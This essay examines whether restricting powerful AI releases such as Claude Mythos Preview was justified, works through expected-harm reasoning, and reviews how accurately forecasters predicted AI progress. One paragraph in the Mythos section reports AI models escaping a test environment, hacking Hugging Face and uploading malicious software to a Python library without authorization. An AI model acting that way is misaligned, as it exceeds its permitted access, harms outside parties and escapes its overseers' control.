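This defence is reasonable but incomplete. Practising caution can be worthwhile even if no harm follows, but the public should have understood that this was practice. Instead, much of the public came away believing that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release. The company had said only that it wasn't sure, but its decision to brief journalists first made that misunderstanding more likely.

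### Claude Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who both signed the GPT-2 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. The software's maintainers had already fixed the examples that Anthropic described.

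Anthropic did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It also committed up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic expected attackers to have a comparable tool fairly soon, and it wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before then. The company said it wanted to release similarly capable models once it had safeguards that could block dangerous uses.

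That day, the independent software developer Simon Willison published *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), in which he accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare. The restriction reminded others of 2019. Within a day, surprisetalk (2026) had posted an old Slate article, *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)*, on the forum Hacker News. One commenter there put GPT-2 on a list of overblown AI warnings and found such claims "tiresome".

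### What the AI Security Institute measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos Preview and had been testing AI systems on computer security since 2023, so it could compare the model with earlier ones. The law firm Stephenson Harwood describes the institute's task as finding out whether the model was a real advance, without judging Anthropic's motives. Outside researchers could not test the full GPT-2 before OpenAI announced it.

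The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

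The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for triggering alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, based on industrial equipment. Tom Quinn, a technology journalist, concluded from this that the jury was "still out" on Anthropic's warning. *Mythos or mirage* (Jowers, 2026), written for a security company that is part of Airbus, warned that earlier waves of enthusiasm for machine learning in security had ended in disappointment.

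The sceptics were right that the tests did not show a threat to every network. But many organizations have weak defences, and software flaws affect well-defended ones too. The institute's results also settled, for Mythos Preview, the main doubt about GPT-2, which was whether the company's model differed from what others already had.

### Was the caution justified?

The abilities were real and kept improving. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on the first simulation could easily be luck, so completing the second is better evidence of progress.

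In November 2025, the institute estimated that AI's abilities in this field were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, which means growth of almost sixfold a year instead of less than threefold. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" the faster trend. Anthropic was thus right that others would soon catch up. Early access was valuable to defenders for this reason, but they had only weeks before a rival had a similar model.

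*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the US government also held models back in June, taking Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricting OpenAI's. By October, Anthropic had opened its strongest security capabilities to more people, but only to security professionals who applied and qualified.

Later incidents give the warning some further support. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face, and that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library used by Python programmers. Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after two such incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). These cases show that capable models can cause trouble on real systems. They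 are weaker evidence for Anthropic's decision in April, because the company mainly feared that attackers would misuse the model, whereas in these incidents the models acted without authorization.

It is harder to tell whether restricting Mythos Preview prevented any attacks. If defenders repair a flaw and nobody exploits it, that doesn't show that anyone would have exploited it otherwise. GPT-2 is easier to judge because OpenAI eventually released the same model to everyone.

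### Why a small chance can be enough

A developer doesn't need to think that harm is likely to have good reason to wait. It needs to compare the expected harm that waiting would prevent with the cost of waiting:

hold back if (risk if released now − risk if released later) × size of the harm > cost of the delay

Suppose releasing a model today has a 2% chance of causing attacks that cost $50 billion, about a tenth of Anthropic's rough estimate of the world's annual losses from cybercrime. A three-month delay would let defenders repair enough software to cut that chance to 0.5%, but would cost $300 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users. Waiting would prevent an expected $750 million of harm (1.5% of $50 billion), for a net benefit of $450 million, even though an immediate release would have had a 98% chance of causing no such attacks.

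These figures are invented, and fairly modest changes to them reverse the answer.

| What changes | Risk now → risk after waiting | Expected harm prevented | Cost of delay | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% → 0.5% | $750 million | $300 million | Wait |
| Harm is less likely | 0.4% → 0.1% | $150 million | $300 million | Release |
| Delay is more expensive | 2% → 0.5% | $750 million | $1 billion | Release |
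| A rival soon releases a similar model | 2% → 1.7% | $150 million | $300 million | Release |

The bottom row is Lipton's objection to OpenAI, that the risk may be as high as the company fears but withholding one model does little to reduce it. This objection applies less to Project Glasswing than to the GPT-2 release, because defenders used the extra time to repair specific flaws, and those repairs also protect against other companies' models.

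The same reasoning explains why someone who thinks AI has only a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, the median in surveys of AI researchers, may still want expensive precautions. But the argument is easy to abuse, because nobody knows whether the chance in the example is 2% or 0.4%, and anyone who imagines a large enough harm can justify any delay. People who use the argument should also say how much a delay would reduce the risk and what would be lost by waiting.

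The developer has a commercial interest in how these figures are judged. It loses sales if it waits, while other people would bear most of the harm from an attack, so it has a reason to release too early. A dramatic warning also advertises how powerful the product is, so the company may have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

### The cost of crying wolf

The example leaves out how a false alarm affects people's response to the next warning. Suppose an unnecessary alarm makes people 5 percentage points less likely to act on the next one, and acting on it would be worth $10 billion. An alarm with a 98% chance of proving unnecessary then has an added expected cost of about $490 million (0.98 × 0.05 × $10 billion), more than the $450 million gained by waiting. If acting on the next warning would be worth only $750 million, the added cost is about $37 million and hardly matters. People who expect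 later models to be far more dangerous should therefore worry most about false alarms, and they are often the ones who want to warn early.

Research on storms gives mixed evidence on whether this loss of trust is real. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false warnings. A one-standard-deviation increase in that rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. But when the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents of the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996, they found that an earlier unnecessary evacuation had little effect on whether people left the next time.

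Neither result transfers easily to AI. Weather services issue many warnings and have nothing to sell, and everyone soon learns whether the storm came. AI companies have issued only a few prominent warnings about their own products, and people still argue about which ones were false. No study gives a figure for AI like the 5 points in the example.

The closest evidence comes from 2019 to 2026. Some programmers remembered GPT-2 and distrusted Anthropic because of it, though a few anonymous comments can't show how common this was. Their distrust didn't stop large companies from joining Project Glasswing or the British government from testing Claude Mythos Preview. Independent tests probably helped, since people who distrust a company can still trust someone else's measurements.

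False alarms also waste effort, but some precautions waste less than others. Fixing real security flaws is useful even if no attack was coming, but a delay that nobody uses to prepare is entirely wasted if the danger never appears.

### Elmore's case for a plan that doesn't change

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people pay far too much attention to revisions of AI timelines. She believes the risk of catastrophe has been too high and too close for at least two years, and that a good policy should work whether dangerous AI arrives soon or late. She advocates an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models until it is safe to continue, and she sees no reason to change her position because of a new forecast. She argues that anyone who has to rethink their strategy whenever a company releases a better model should have planned for better models from the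 start.

She has also seen people treat the median date as a deadline. They abandoned projects that might have peaked in 2029 and spent months looking for faster ones, which were often worse.

One critic agreed that people plan too much around a single year but thought forecasts were still useful. The critic argued that most officials have not spent years reading about AI, and that a careful forecast can persuade them the subject deserves attention. Elmore replied that forecasts tend to cause panic and invite quibbles about dates, and that officials will listen more once the public is worried.

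Elmore's advice is good for anyone whose plan is better than the alternatives at every plausible date. Whether a pause is such a plan depends on the same quantities as in the example above. Someone who thinks the danger is high on any timeline can ignore most new forecasts, as Elmore does. Someone who thinks the danger is low, or that a pause would have serious downsides, may change their mind about pausing because of a new forecast. Shorter measures, such as a three-month delay to repair software, depend even more on timing.

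### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. This went further than restricting a release, because the model did not yet exist. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and that safety work needed time to catch up. Anthropic now wanted at least six weeks to protect its model weights from theft and improve the model's *alignment*, how well its behaviour matches what people intend.

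No particular incident prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and Amodei said he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors did not seem troubled.

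In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) questioned whether even this delay was real, asking if Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter thought that an employee would expose a fake pause.

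Eli Lifland, whose AI Futures Project had called for an industry-wide pause earlier that month, welcomed the announcement but thought it far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he suspected this was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can begin in January with better methods than it had in November.

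Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI. Lifland expected this to matter more if the company kept it up, because it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compared the promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

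Lifland's figure of 2 to 3 days measures only how much later dangerous AI would arrive. It excludes whatever Anthropic achieves in the six weeks, such as making its models harder to steal, which was the stated purpose of the delay.

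## How accurate the forecasts and the updates have been

Whether AI forecasts have been accurate is a separate question from whether forecasters have revised them by the right amount. Suppose someone gives an event a 5% chance, then sees evidence that should raise it to 30% but raises it only to 10%. If the event happens, the revision improved the forecast but was still much too small. Researchers have scored AI forecasts several times in recent years and found that forecasters usually expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did. Hardly anyone has studied the size of the revisions.

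### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

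| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, so one such surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Four in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. If the four results were independent, their combined probability would be about 65 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But related language models produced most of the results, so the experts' real advantage was smaller.

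The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year by a factor of at least 30.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one assuming nothing would change and the other assuming the current trend would continue. Many questions concerned rare events or slowly changing quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the evidence did not show that even the median beat the trend rule.

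The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views about human extinction deserved more trust, but the most accurate participants were no more or less worried than the least accurate. The Olympiad result is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, nor is their accuracy on other questions a good reason to accept those estimates.

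### Benchmarks beat forecasts, and other measures did not

Other studies had already found the same error on benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, and the actual scores fell far into the upper tail of their forecasts.

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Open Philanthropy (2023) found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. But forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures such as the share prices of technology companies.

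The analysis also suggests that the forecasters were overconfident. When a forecast was too optimistic, the true value was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were well calibrated, four times as many outcomes would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th. About 70% of the forecasts still did better than spreading the probability evenly over the permitted range.

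The analyst had doubts about the conclusion that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects on the world lag behind, because some of the other measures had little to do with AI. Many of the world's fastest supercomputers, for example, run physical simulations and have no graphics chips. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT had much effect.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to make forecasts for that year. Epoch AI worked with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the 421 responses.

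| | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, or 72% with o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
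| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, somewhat high on one and too low on two. Some people who guessed low on Cybench misjudged companies' behaviour rather than AI's abilities. They expected companies to be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

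The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Many respondents expected it to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Although the survey's starting figure was partly out of date, even tripling the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have given $19.2 billion, which is far too low. This is evidence against the idea that forecasters underestimate test scores and overestimate everything else. They did overestimate public concern, however, and a few gave figures above 5% because they expected job losses to alarm voters.

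The AI Digest recruited these respondents mostly through its newsletter and social media, and they were not typical. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Even this group underestimated how much customers would pay for AI.

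People with very short timelines expected faster progress on the benchmarks, but they were no more accurate than the rest. One reason is that people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it. A year of correct benchmark forecasts can't show whether he is right.

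### Is the Metaculus crowd better than a coin?

Forecasting sites often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Grilo (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions*, pointed out that Metaculus users scored 0.237 on one category of AI questions, where lower is better. That is barely better than saying 50% every time. Metaculus replied that this category was only a small part of its AI questions. On all 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, the ordinary crowd forecast scored 0.207, and a version that gives more weight to forecasters with good records scored 0.182. Forecasts of quantities did better still, with an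 average error score of 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly.

Metaculus was defending its own product, but it rightly pointed out that a score of 0.207 can mean the questions were hard. If an event truly has a 30% chance, even a perfect forecaster's expected score is 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²). Metaculus simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd answering the same questions, and that crowd scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

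The crowd did worse when it had to look further ahead. In the category that Grilo criticized, its forecasts made a year before the answer was known scored 0.254, slightly worse than chance. The weighted version did better, scoring 0.107. Only 13 questions had been open that long, too few to judge either version with much confidence, and all were much shorter-term than a forecast of AGI.

### Ranges that were too narrow

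Overconfidence can show up before anyone knows the answers. Late in 2024, Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked them to answer each with a range that they were 90% sure would contain the truth.

For one question, readers gave a range for the share of human contestants that the best available AI would beat in a well-known programming contest. Carlini (2025) explained that no possible result lay inside more than half of these ranges, so at least half the readers were bound to be wrong. If the ranges had been well calibrated, only about a tenth would have missed. Readers were free to enter ranges as wide as 0% to 100%, but some chose ranges entirely below the middle of the field, a level Carlini thought existing models had probably already reached.

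He found the same overconfidence on every topic, both among people who expected mass unemployment and among those who thought AI was a fad. His readers volunteered and had nothing to gain from careful answers, and people tend to give narrow ranges on other subjects too. The finding still matters for how experts react to demonstrations, because someone whose range is too narrow will often be surprised and have to make large revisions.

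### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored the previous eighteen months of AI forecasts, including his own. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it by less, and that company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
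| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most LEAP panelists: AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic would earn at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027*: the largest AI company would earn at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion |

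Todd scored five of his own formal forecasts. Three outcomes fell within his stated ranges, and in the other two cases progress was much faster than he forecast. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

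Todd blames two mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued. He also misread small gains on benchmarks where scores were low. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the number of problems solved, and an equivalent gain from 10% would reach 20%, not 12%.

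More accurate forecasts were possible at the time. The AI Digest's respondents gave a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, which was right. In or after August 2025, Todd gave a lower figure for the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, so the panel as a whole was further off. The general claim that "experts were too slow" hides differences between the AI Digest's respondents and the LEAP panel in who had joined and how closely they followed benchmarks.

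His verdict on company leaders is generous. By his account, things they promised within six months took six to eighteen months, so their timelines were off by as much as a factor of three. Leaders also choose what to predict, whereas panelists answer a fixed list of questions. The scorecard appeared after a run of remarkable results in mathematics, and sceptics would probably have scored better in a similar exercise in September 2025, a month after the disappointment over GPT-5.

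### Who chose the questions

The choice of forecasting questions can unintentionally affect whether forecasters look too optimistic or too pessimistic. Forecasts on Open Philanthropy's 69 questions showed no overall bias because errors on benchmarks offset errors on computing power and research papers. With more benchmark questions, the same forecasters would have looked too pessimistic, and with more questions about papers, too optimistic. About half of the AI Digest's survey covered benchmarks related to AI research because the survey was meant to track the future described in *AI 2027*. Todd compared forecasts he had found interesting enough to revisit.

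Benchmarks are also an unrepresentative sample of AI's abilities. Their designers choose tasks that current models fail but that a computer can grade, and companies then work to raise the scores. Forecasters who underestimate these scores might still be right about messier work that benchmarks don't measure.

Nearly all the questions with answers so far are short-term. The institute scored 38 questions, 22% of the tournament's total, and the next group won't be settled until 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones six months to two years away, with a record of each person's accuracy. These would produce far more data, but the 2022 tournament suggests that good short-term forecasters may still disagree about the longer term.

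### How to test revisions without knowing the right answer

None of these scores shows whether people changed their forecasts by the right amount. Judging a single revision requires knowing how strong the evidence was, which is usually what people disagree about. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021) get around this problem for large sets of forecasts. They measure how far the forecasts move and compare that with how much more certain the forecasters become.

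They define the uncertainty of a forecast *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes. If someone updates correctly, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. For a single change from *p* to *q*, a little algebra gives:

movement − fall in uncertainty = (*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (1 − 2*p*)(*q* − *p*)

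By conservation of expected evidence, the average of *q* is *p*. The right-hand side therefore averages zero, whatever the evidence was.

For example, the chance of getting two heads from two tosses of a fair coin is 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first toss is heads, the correct forecast rises to 50%, but a forecaster who overreacts might go to 70%.

| Tosses | Correct forecasts | Movement | Excitable forecasts | Movement |
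|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads (1 in 4) | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.3125 | 25% → 70% → 100% | 0.2925 |
| Heads, tails (1 in 4) | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.3125 | 25% → 70% → 0% | 0.6925 |
| Tails first (1 in 2) | 25% → 0% | 0.0625 | 25% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| Average | | 0.1875 | | 0.2775 |

The correct forecaster's movement averages 0.1875, exactly the uncertainty at the start. The excitable one moves 48% too much on average. The test needs many cases, though, because when both tosses are heads the excitable forecaster moves less than the correct one and looks like the better forecaster. One person's record on one question can never show underreaction, and it can show overreaction only if the swings are very large. Someone who started at 50%, for example, would have to swing between 25% and 75% about eleven times.

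The test is also hard to apply to AGI timelines because it works on probabilities, and most people who revise a timeline report only a median year. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of changes in a person's expected value is consistent with correct reasoning if we don't know how uncertain the person was. A forecaster who moves from 2032 to 2029 and then to 2033 may be overreacting, or may have thought a very wide range of dates plausible all along.

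Excess movement can also come from overconfidence in the first forecast, not only from overreacting to news. The superforecasters gave an Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance. Moving from there to 100% counts as about 0.95 of movement, whereas the initial uncertainty was only 0.02. A forecaster who started at 2.3% and ignored every development in AI until the medal would have the same excess. If events given a 2.3% chance keep happening, the test will show too much movement because the first forecasts were overconfident.

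### What the test has found

Augenblick and Rabin compared how much forecasts moved with how much uncertainty fell in a tournament run for the US intelligence agencies, in which 3,408 people made 593,218 forecasts about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. According to the 2019 draft of *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised their forecasts too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half too. Prices on the betting site Betfair moved only about 5% too much.

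Grilo's analysis of Metaculus appears to be the only one that applies the test to AI questions, and nobody seems to have applied it to AGI timelines. He looked at 199 AI questions during the second half of the time each was open. He couldn't rule out that the crowd was updating correctly, but his method was weak. He tested each question separately, although the test is designed for large collections, and he mixed probabilities with forecasts of quantities, to which this version of the test doesn't apply.

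Dividing his average movement by his average fall in uncertainty, as the economists recommend, gives a ratio of about 1.5 for AI questions (0.0219 to 0.0144) and about 1.25 for all 5,335 questions on the site. This is only a hint that the crowd changes its mind too much about AI, because the question types are mixed.

Grilo also found that the crowd was less accurate on AI questions where its forecasts had moved too much. That correlation is based on only 33 questions, and he calculated 17 such correlations for AI, so about one would look significant by chance. As a commenter noted, an unexpected event would also produce both the inaccuracy and the excessive movement, since it makes the earlier forecasts wrong and leads people to change them.

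### Do people who update in small steps do better?

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), another study of the same intelligence tournament, compared 515 forecasters on 481 questions. It measured how often and by how much each person revised their forecasts on half of the questions, then checked that person's accuracy on the other half. People who made frequent, small changes scored 0.29, while those who made rare, large ones scored 0.43, on a scale where lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.5. The average change was 20 percentage points, but for superforecasters it was 11.

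The study does not support the idea that AI experts should react less to new models. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with changes 30% smaller, accuracy fell by up to 4%. Making the changes 20% to 30% larger raised accuracy by 0.3%. Forecasters who made small changes were more accurate mainly because they had started with better forecasts and had less to correct. Forecasters who had an hour's training, part of it on how often similar events had happened in the past, were more accurate and made changes that were 12% smaller.

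The simulation suggests that people reacted slightly too little, but Atanasov and colleagues also ran the excess-movement test and found too much movement, especially among people who made large changes. Both findings can be true. Suppose an event has an even chance, and someone lowers their forecast from 90% to 60%. The revision is too small, but the forecast moved by 0.09 (0.3²) while its uncertainty rose from 0.09 to 0.24, so it counts as excess movement.

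Nobody appears to have repeated the study with AI forecasts, and there is reason to doubt that the result would be the same. The study's typical question was open for 81 days and concerned politics, where news usually arrives gradually. Atanasov and colleagues warn that small updates may not be best where information comes in a few large pieces, as in drug trials. Some AI news also comes in large pieces. For example, a forecaster should have moved by more than five points on the Riemann hypothesis when a computer certified the proof.

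### The panel that answered twice

The best direct evidence on how AI experts revise their views comes from the 264 LEAP panelists who rated AI's likely importance by 2040 in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. They gave a probability for each level of a scale on which credit cards are a 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is an 8 ("of the century") and agriculture is a 9 ("of the millennium"). The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of the panelists had a average rating in spring within one point of their earlier one, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point.

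Those nine months included the coding agents that led Kokotajlo and Greenblatt to shorten their timelines, so the stability could be a sign of underreaction. But a one-point band is wide on this scale. The experts' average rose by 0.20, equivalent to moving a fifth of all the probability up one level, for instance from "decade" to "century". The share of experts who thought "century" was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. A panelist who already expected AI to matter as much as electricity had also expected something like the coding agents, and had no reason to change their forecast much when the agents arrived.

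Another forecast in the spring 2026 survey is stronger evidence that the panel was too slow. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success on METR's measure. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

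Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's long-run trend. But the AI Futures Project's forecasters had just estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. At those rates, the December figure would have been about 5.5 to 6.4 hours, and Todd predicted 6. Anthropic had also announced Mythos Preview two weeks before the survey opened, so anyone following the news had reason to expect a new record soon.

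This forecast was inaccurate, but it wasn't necessarily an underreaction. A panelist might have known about the faster growth since 2024 and reasonably doubted that it would last. But forecasters had also underestimated benchmark results from 2019 to 2023, in the 2022 tournament and on the first LEAP questions. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that people are learning too little from each one. This is only moderate evidence of underreaction, because the forecasters were mostly different people each time and the AI Digest's respondents didn't fit the pattern.

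Individual panelists, by contrast, may have revised their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin show that when people who reason correctly revise an expected value, the average squared change equals the average fall in variance, a measure of how spread out the forecast is. More than a quarter of the LEAP panelists moved by over one point, so the average squared change was above 0.26. The experts' combined forecast in 2026 had a variance of roughly 1.2 to 1.5, and individuals' forecasts would usually be narrower than that. Changes this large would be justified only if the panelists had become considerably more certain in nine months. The institute has every panelist's full set of probabilities, so it could check whether they did.

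If they did not, many of the changes were probably noise. Some people may have given one hurried answer in 2025 and a different one in 2026. Random changes mostly cancel out in an average, so a panel can respond too slowly as a group while many of its members change their forecasts too much. In experiments by Augenblick and colleagues, people similarly overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence.

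### Objections to LEAP's wording

LEAP's first survey also described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, and critics objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can plan and book a family holiday well. Panelists who expected less than that had no scenario that matched their view. One of the report's authors replied that they could still choose the slow scenario as the best match, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached it.

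The question also asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, which is why the institute later reworded its report. A panelist would answer "30%" whether they were 51% or 99% sure that 30% of the panel would choose the slow scenario, so the answer doesn't give the chance that progress will be slow.

These objections are serious for estimates of how much progress the panel expects, but they matter less for the comparison between 2025 and 2026, which used a different question. Panelists gave probabilities directly, on a scale that runs well below "technology of the decade", and any bias in the wording was there both times. What counts as a "technology of the century" is still a matter of opinion, and some people may have changed their idea of the scale instead of their view of AI. The time-horizon forecast avoids this problem because METR publishes the answer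 as a number.
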